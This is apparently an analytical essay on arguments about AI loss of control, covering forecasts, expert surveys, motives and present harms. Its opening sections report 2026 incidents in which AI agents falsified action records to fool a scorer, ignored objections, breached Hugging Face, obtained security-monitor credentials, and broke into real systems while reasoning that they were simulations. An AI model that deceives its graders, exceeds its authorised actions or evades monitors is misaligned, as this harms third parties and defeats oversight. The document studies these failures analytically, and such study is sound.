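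Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all of them small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. The agents were usually trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This looks more like cheating on an exam than rebelling, but an agent that can hide cheating from a scorer may be able to hide other things from a supervisor.

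The agents restrained one another to some extent. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another paused because the attack seemed unauthorized, but continued after a different agent posted "GO". Involving many AI systems therefore produced both objections to the attack and pressure to ignore them.

To find out what the models could do, OpenAI had run the test without many of the safeguards in its public products. It had also not switched on the monitors that read agents' written reasoning. It later ran its current monitors on the records and found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In another test, the instructions and surrounding software used in the public version of ChatGPT made a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack computer infrastructure.

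People also missed earlier signs. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service they were using to communicate. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and restarted the tests. The people in charge of the repair had not understood what the board was for. By July 8 the agents had set up a new one.

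Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how its AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack before anyone at the company knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so it ran a freely available model on its own computers. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defenders need powerful AI too.

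OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, after the agents had turned to its internal research systems. The company connected the two attacks the next day. Axios reports that the agents had been able to read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools. A safeguard protects much less well if the system it monitors can obtain its credentials.

### Four break-ins at Anthropic

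In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were instructed to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In each case one copy of Claude worked alone, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours.

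In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model eventually reached a real security company's database. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it could see was a simulation. Anthropic later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its beliefs.

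Anthropic's researchers tested this by restarting the Mythos 5 run from various points and editing the evidence available to the model. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it generally continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless about the consequences. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they were doing.

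Of the other models, one stopped its attack once it recognized that the systems were real, although it usually continued when researchers reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. Hints that nobody had authorized the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed.

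Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which had happened in January. Staff discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

The company then checked whether its monitors would have caught the attacks. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably did. But a monitor that reviews reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The model and the AI checking it failed for the same reason, and such shared failures make several layers of protection less useful than they seem.

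In a simulated version of the exercise, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. These figures may not predict behavior on real systems, and Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave this badly.

### Security failures or weakening oversight

Zack Korman thinks the lesson of such incidents is about ordinary security. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, begins with an OpenAI agent that got into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, in an email to a public inbox. The government says there is no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's health records. Korman's wider argument runs as follows:

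1. People who fear extinction imagine a "machine god", an AI intelligent enough to get past any security control.
2. If that is what superintelligence means, no security control could contain it, by definition.
3. These people therefore treat alignment as the only hope and neglect security.
4. Neglecting security makes AI more dangerous, so the people giving the warnings are themselves a risk.

Korman is right that we can't learn from a definition whether a real AI could defeat a particular safeguard. The incidents also support him on the value of security. OpenAI had not turned on monitors that would probably have caught its agents, and Anthropic thinks its break-ins would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet.

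The third step is weaker. Some people who worry about loss of control work mainly on security and monitoring, including Greenblatt's colleagues at Redwood Research. OpenAI also gave a different reason for reducing its safeguards: to measure what its models could do. And carelessness doesn't fully explain the failure, because OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about.

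Chan and colleagues, by contrast, link the Hugging Face incident to the weakening of human oversight and note that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee. Companies could use AI to supervise AI, but Chan and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Anthropic's experience with its monitor supports this view.

The two readings are compatible. Poor security gave the agents a way out, and misalignment led them to use it. Little harm would have resulted if the models had stayed within their instructions despite the mistaken internet connection, or if the environment had been properly sealed. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) also looks for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. But as models get better at finding flaws, security has to improve just to provide the same protection.

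Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lost control permanently. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* discusses a distinction by Samuel Hammond, one of Chan's co-authors, between an AI that misbehaves and a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The companies' agents misbehaved, but they do not seem to have gone rogue in this sense. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* uses the incidents to support its view that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The incidents are good evidence that safeguards can fail, but much weaker evidence about when AI will be capable enough for such a failure to be catastrophic, or about whether it would resist people who tried to stop it.

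The Hugging Face attack counts against one part of the optimistic case. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI systems would have to work reliably in less important settings before anyone trusted them with more. But the main model in the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it did the damage during a test. Customers had never used it, so they could not have rejected it. Outside scrutiny also depended partly on OpenAI's cooperation. Platformer points out that the company did not have to publish so much detail.

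### The time needed to find and fix faults

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting of a message board at OpenAI and the alarm that led the company to stop the tests. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident. If AI progress were ten times as fast, the first delay would cover about a year and a half of progress at the old pace, and the second about six years. By the time a company discovered that a model was faulty, it might have used that model to help build several successors.

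Detection could become faster too. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and it eventually wants to automate shutdowns. Safeguards like these could keep up with much faster AI.

Understanding what went wrong is harder to speed up. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no definite cause. A company that doesn't know why a dangerous system misbehaved can still stop it, but can't be confident that the next one will be safe. During an intelligence explosion, the company would have to either wait for an explanation while its rivals advanced or continue without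 one.

### Narayanan's exception

In his September 2026 note, Narayanan accepts that people could lose control if they left AI research entirely to AI. He thinks it is good that research still depends on people, because this gives them opportunities to inspect the work and intervene. They don't have to supervise every task, as long as there are enough of these opportunities and companies invest in understanding and controlling AI. But these safeguards might no longer be enough under "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people. Narayanan would rather regulate that loop than limit computing power or try to ban superintelligence. He quotes OpenAI's statement that people could lose practical control over AI development if they no longer understood the research.

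This is a large concession, because some AI companies are trying to automate as much of their research as they can. Narayanan still expects people to remain necessary, since many research tasks are hard to specify. If AI learned to do those tasks, people would stay involved only if companies or governments chose to keep them. He and Kapoor argued in 2025 that companies that require human approval for every action tend to lose to less careful rivals. The same could happen to a company that kept people in its research process when no other company did, so a rule requiring human involvement would probably have to apply to all the leading companies at once.

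Narayanan has not conceded that a closed loop would produce superintelligence, because he thinks the main bottlenecks lie outside AI research and would remain. He and the researchers who fear an explosion can therefore support the same restriction while disagreeing about what would happen without it.

Control could also weaken before AI development is fully automated. A person who approves a summary of a month's work by AI is still involved, but may not be able to tell whether the summary is accurate. Regulators would need to know whether the people involved could still find a serious fault, not just how many people there are. A company could test this by planting faults.

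### Losing control without an explosion

The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he encounters is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He is increasingly skeptical that this is the right discussion to have.

If premise 2 were false, AI could still become far more capable than people over ten or twenty years of steady progress, and it could still be misaligned. But people would have longer to notice and correct the misalignment, so premise 5 would be less likely to be true.

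Refuting premise 2 would lower the estimated risk of losing control, but how much depends on how well people would use the extra time. In an invented example, an explosion has a 30 percent chance of happening, and people would lose control in 40 percent of cases with an explosion and 15 percent of cases without one. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.15, or 22.5 percent. Proving that an explosion was impossible would reduce it to 15 percent. The reduction would be much larger for someone who thought slow progress was almost perfectly safe.

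In 2011, Vladimir Nesov argued in a comment on lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011) that control could also be lost slowly. Nesov expected an explosion but objected to treating it as the only reason to worry. He argued that if people gradually modified their own minds with new technology, human values could lose their influence over the future just as irreversibly as in an explosion.

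*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies a similar idea to institutions. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people wanted. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, for instance, could more easily ignore its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues do.

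Nobody would have to intend this outcome. A company that kept people in jobs that AI did better would lose customers, and a country that did so might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losing influence in one area could cause people to lose it in others. As people became less important to the economy, they would have less money and bargaining power to influence politics, and the resulting laws could speed up their replacement by AI.

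This argument assumes that AI can replace people in most important work, which is a weaker version of premise 3. It does not depend on sudden acceleration, and it barely depends on premise 4, because each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked. Monitors and emergency stops would therefore be of little use, since they are meant for systems that break their instructions, and there might not be any.

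A skeptic could reply that people would still own the AI. If the owners kept real control, power would be extremely concentrated, but humanity would not have lost control to AI. Under competitive pressure, though, owners might delegate more and more decisions until they no longer understood what was being decided. A skeptic could also reply that voters would see the change coming and could tax AI companies or reserve some decisions for people. Voters would have much more time than in an explosion, but they would need to act while governments still depended on them.

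Past automation gives some grounds for optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when machines take over a task, its value falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do. This has worked for two centuries, but it depends on there always being enough valuable work left for people. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about AI turning against its makers than about inequality, concentrated power and the decline of democracy, which they consider very serious dangers but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic because they expect people's loss of influence to become permanent once institutions no longer need them.

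## What forecasts, expert surveys and charges of self-interest can show

Some skeptics object that the fear can't be tested and that the probabilities people attach to it are guesses, or that the people giving the warnings gain from them. These objections don't show which premise is false, but if they are right, even someone who can't find the flaw in the argument should give the warnings less weight.

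### Whether anything could refute the fear

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked what testable hypothesis people who warn about AI are proposing and what would falsify it. He complained that they mostly answer that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen.

He is right that the argument's last step, permanent loss of control, can't be usefully tested. Nobody can run the experiment, and if the prediction came true, the confirmation would come too late to help. The opposite prediction, that AI will never take control, has the same problem, because only a disaster could refute it.

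Researchers can test the earlier steps by looking for their consequences. If companies automated most of their research and progress then slowed, that would be strong evidence against premise 2. METR's researchers did not expect to find much acceleration at Anthropic, and they could have found none.

Andreessen's complaint applies best to one defense of premise 4, Bostrom's treacherous turn, because good behavior in tests can't count as evidence against a treacherous turn. Anyone who relies on this idea needs to say what other evidence would count against it. Christiano's worry about training is less open to the complaint, because it implies that models will keep finding ways to cheat on their tasks unless training changes.

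### Probabilities without a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor argued more carefully in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of many similar drivers (a reference class), but there are no records of earlier civilizations that built superintelligence. There is also no accepted theory for calculating the risk, as there is for some asteroids. That leaves estimates based on personal judgment, which Pinker calls "moods with decimal points," and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates.

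A probability of this kind can still be meaningful. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent thinks it about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. If they count extinction by AI as one way of losing control, they can't consistently put its chance above 10 percent. Giving numbers makes such inconsistencies easy to spot, but consistent estimates can still be badly wrong.

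*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from under 0.01 percent, for LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent.

The estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. The list gives Christiano's figure as 46 percent, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent.

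Answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys, written by Grace, mentions an experiment in which people saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction as "1 in" some number. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that the effect has appeared only once, as far as she knows, and that someone who meant 0.0001 percent would be more likely to write 0 or 1 than 5. Even so, a firm belief should not shift that much with the way the question is asked.

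A good record on other questions cannot settle who is right either. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November he told his audience at the Hinton Lectures that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years."

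The November warning can at least be tested, because it gives a date. Suppose that by "high" he meant 30 percent, and that a skeptic says 1 percent. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, that result favors the skeptic by only about 1.4 to 1, because the skeptic gave it a 99 percent chance and he gave it 70 percent. A good record of forecasting elections and wars doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a risk of one in ten from one in a thousand.

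Multiplying probabilities for the five premises shows how fragile these estimates are. The figures in the table are invented, and each is the probability of a premise if the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI takes over most AI research | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| 2. Progress accelerates sharply | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 3. AI far surpasses people in abilities that bring power | 60% | 70% | 80% |
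| 4. Some of these systems are misaligned | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 5. People fail to stop them in time | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| All five | 2.7% | 7.1% | 16% |

Adding or subtracting ten percentage points on each premise changes the total almost sixfold, and few people know their own confidence in premise 3 to within ten points.

The calculation also goes wrong if we treat the premises as independent. People are more likely to miss a misaligned system when progress is very fast and the system is much more capable than they are. Someone might expect people to fail to stop 20 percent of misaligned systems in ordinary times but 40 percent during an intelligence explosion. Using the 20 percent figure by mistake would halve the middle total.

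Splitting a prediction into more steps tends to make it look less likely, and this applies to optimistic predictions too. For AI development to go well, companies might have to notice every serious fault, admit it, repair it and persuade their rivals to do the same. Multiplying the probabilities of those steps would make a good outcome look unlikely. The table also covers only one route to loss of control. If people lost control more slowly in a tenth of the remaining cases, the middle total would rise from about 7 to about 16 percent.

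So the objection succeeds against anyone who treats an estimate of 7 percent as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small or that governments can avoid guessing. As AI Impacts points out, a decision to rush a technology or to regulate it carefully already depends on guesses about harms and benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. That test is sensible for modest measures such as better monitoring, but it doesn't help with drastic ones, such as a long pause, which are worthwhile only if the risk is large.

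### What AI researchers believe

Grace has led a series of surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the most recent, which she ran in 2024 and published in 2026. In it, she asked researchers how likely advances in AI were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half of them put the chance at 10 percent or more, and that 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

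News reports often describe Grace's survey question as being about the risk of extinction, but it also covers permanent disempowerment. It is therefore a fairly good question about loss of control but a poor one about whether everyone will die. Grace says it is unclear how much of the probability her respondents gave was for literal extinction, and she has some evidence that the share is low.

The answers also depend on the wording. In 2023, some researchers answered the general question, while others, chosen at random, answered one about a catastrophe caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. The median was 5 percent for the general question and 10 percent for the narrower one. These medians can't both be right, because a catastrophe with one particular cause is never more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the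 published version of that survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The "over half" in 2024 therefore may not be an increase.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 survey's framing and its ties to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly emphasizes dangers from AI. Researchers frightened of AI may also have been more likely to take part. Only 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 people Grace contacted did so.

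In an extreme example of this, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the talk was between 40 and 60 percent.

Grace took precautions against this. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and offered payment, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when they saw the word "extinction." She also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result, though it doesn't show how the 85 percent who did not respond would have answered.

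The first survey, in 2016, asked researchers whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29 percent thought this likely and half thought it unlikely. The median respondent already gave human-level AI a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have put that risk at 5 percent or more without thinking the explosion argument likely to be correct.

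Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

The surveys refute the claim that only a fringe takes the danger seriously, which is mainly what Grace uses them for. They are much weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. The researchers in the 2024 survey were poor at predicting even its abilities. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

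### What a good forecasting record shows

That failure was part of a pattern. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks people would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

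Todd himself predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

Some forecasts were out of date almost at once. In a survey that began on April 20, 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts, superforecasters and the public forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Each group's median fell between 3 and 3.5 hours. According to Todd, models had reached 3 hours by the end of April.

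Williams (2026) adds in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that it achieved one in July of that year. By contrast, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the next five years of AI has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo later became the lead author of *AI 2027*. By one estimate, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in that scenario, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts.

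These misses amount to one large mistake about the speed of AI progress, repeated across many questions. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and Todd says he was unsure whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who guessed that it wouldn't was wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue. Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on growth or employment by this point, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

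The most accurate forecasters correctly predicted what AI could do and how much money it would earn, which bears on premises 1 to 3. That record doesn't show that they can also predict whether AI will have dangerous aims or whether people will catch the problem. Those are separate questions, and they matter for estimates like Kokotajlo's, which Alexander reports as about an 80 percent chance that AI kills everyone. Similarly, correctly predicting how fast airliners would become doesn't show that someone can predict how often they would crash.

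The table shows roughly how much this leaves open. If premises 1 to 3 were certain, the chance of losing control would be 20 percent in the middle column and 12 and 30 percent in the other two. A perfect forecast of AI's abilities would raise the estimate a good deal, but people could still disagree widely about the outcome.

The record also counts against some skeptics. Several, including Pinker in 2022, expected the danger to remain distant because AI would improve slowly, and anyone who was calm for that reason should be less calm now. The record does much less to weaken skeptics' doubts about AI's aims or about how quickly new abilities affect the economy.

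### Who gains from the warnings

The argument over motives grew much louder on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Coxon seems to have expected suspicion, since he wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

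Gary Marcus, Andrew Ng (a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI) and the science writer Philip Ball have all argued that such warnings serve the industry. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball is concerned more with who sets the terms of debate than with deliberate deception. He thinks the companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and may now believe it themselves. He thinks a technology dangerous enough to end the world supports that myth. He objects that journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities on humanity's future because they had helped build AI.

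In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng lists several incentives to frighten people about AI. Large companies can use the fear to push for rules that burden their competitors, especially those that give their models away. A technology that could destroy the world sounds valuable to investors. People who raise alarms get attention and can present themselves as saviors, and some can sell services that help companies comply with the new rules. Someone praised for a mild warning may make a stronger one next time and then feel bound to stay consistent.

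Alexander says the stories of a corporate plot are clearly false. Most of the researchers in Grace's survey were academics with no company to promote, and over half of them still saw a risk of at least 10 percent. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Kokotajlo quit OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

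Alexander also shows that some company leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, debated the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said in an interview that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety as their number grew.

This is a strong reply to the claim that the companies invented the fear to sell products. It is weaker against Ng's other points, because a person can sincerely hold a belief and also profit from repeating it. People who already thought AI might become overwhelmingly powerful also had more reason than others to start these companies, so the founders' agreement with each other is not much evidence that they are right.

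Whether a company gains from its warnings depends on what it asks for. A license that costs millions of dollars would hurt small competitors most, as Ng fears. But the employees who signed the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wanted tools that would apply to every company at the frontier, including their own. Slower progress at the frontier would give competitors time to catch up, which a market leader would not normally want. Still, a company can be right about a danger and also lobby for rules that suit it, so the rules need checking even if the warning is sound.

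Some critics of AI safety advocates also have financial backing. Tyler Johnston, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, studied the wave of attacks on safety advocates that followed Coxon's resignation. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) sorted more than 10,000 tweets into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult." Many came from accounts linked to the White House, to political groups that the AI industry supports, and to Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded. Johnston concedes that safety groups are well funded too, and that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry. Because he found the tweets by searching for these attacks, his data can't establish what share of all critics has a financial interest.

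A speaker's motive affects how much we should learn from a warning. Self-interest can make a warning nearly useless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Suppose an executive would warn about AI 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract investors. A listener who thought there was a 10 percent chance of danger should raise that to about 14 percent after the executive's warning. If an academic with nothing to gain would warn 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't, the academic's warning should raise the same listener's estimate from 10 to 40 percent.

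Motive therefore matters most where we have to take someone's word. Outsiders can't check how much AI has sped up work inside Anthropic, and the company's interest in the answer is a good reason for caution. Motive matters much less for a published experiment that others can repeat, or an equation anyone can work through. We can't answer Andreessen's question about testability by pointing to his investments, or refute premise 4 by pointing to Amodei's shares. Ng himself admits that individual motives are hard to guess and says that arguments about the substance should matter most.

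There is some evidence that the disagreement is about substance. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI into separate premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and much less over values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do today and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the study covers only the reasons people give, which may not be why they hold their views. But if these are the real points of dispute, better evidence could narrow them, while exposing anyone's finances would not.

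### Accepting the direction and doubting the speed

Dan Williams, a philosopher who writes the blog Conspicuous Cognition, suggests a form of skepticism that takes the forecasting record seriously. He divides the view he doubts into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research and speed it up dramatically, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Each claim predicts a direction of change, its speed and its scale. Williams calls skeptics responsible if they accept that AI is improving rapidly, don't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, and don't assume that human minds do something no machine could copy. He counts Pinker and Narayanan among these responsible skeptics.

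In his view, the best skeptical arguments don't dispute the predicted direction of change. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual than people who predict an intelligence explosion expect. This description fits the economic arguments about scarce computing well, as it does Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will take decades to spread through the economy.

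He is doubtful partly because extraordinary changes are rare, so a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. This is a fair starting point, but the result depends on what we compare AI with. Most predictions of imminent upheaval have been wrong, but most of the errors in predictions about AI's abilities since early 2025 have been underestimates.

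Williams doesn't think any of the skeptical arguments is decisive. He concludes that skeptics must accept that the people they doubt might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. A skeptic who is 80 percent sure that an intelligence explosion won't happen still gives it a 20 percent chance.

All three of his claims are about how capable AI will become and how much it will change. Someone could accept them all and still expect AI to follow instructions, because they don't address what goals it will have. Doubts about speed have an advantage over most claims in this debate because events will soon test them. If AI research is largely automated by 2030 and progress has not accelerated much further, the skeptics will have been right about premise 2.

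## Whether fear of losing control draws attention from present harms

AI already harms people without being superintelligent. Software can discriminate against job applicants, police can use facial recognition to identify protesters, criminals use AI for fraud, and some people come to depend on chatbots in ways that damage their health. James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes Amazon warehouses where handheld devices choose workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind.

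Many critics think that warnings about losing control of AI draw attention away from harms like these. This is an objection to giving the danger priority, and it does not challenge the five premises, because the treatment of warehouse workers is not evidence about whether a future AI will be misaligned. The objection combines four claims that need different evidence: that talk of catastrophe makes the public worry less about present harms, that it takes money and researchers away from work on them, that it uses up legislators' time, and that it helps companies avoid responsibility.

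### From the pause letter to the autumn of 2026

The charge became prominent in spring 2023. On March 28, the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, known for a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, replied three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called the danger from "powerful digital minds" imaginary, but agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic media.

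That June, *Nature* published an editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), its editors argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race to develop AI and lets a few technology executives dominate the debate. Thorstad argued similarly in 2024 that companies use talk of existential risk to look responsible and deflect attention from the harm they are causing.

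Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 revived the charge. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, called for urgent laws against the dangers AI already poses, including fraud, AI-generated child pornography and deepfakes that undermine democracy. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, gave an interview in November that Mills (2026) published as *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. Mollick wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. He also wants more discussion of what AI is doing to schools and could do for health care.

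Mollick says that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, so his complaint could hold even if the danger is real. It depends on whether attention to one danger draws attention away from others.

### Public concern

The best evidence about the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

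One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

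The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
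| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 is statistically significant after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested, and it counts against the distraction claim. The fall of 0.42 in May fits the claim but narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051), and there was no such fall in the larger June experiment. Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of the two about equally.

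This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if they had to choose, because participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten, while voters and donors often have to favor one. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks or sign a petition, but their published test of the distraction claim relies on the ratings.

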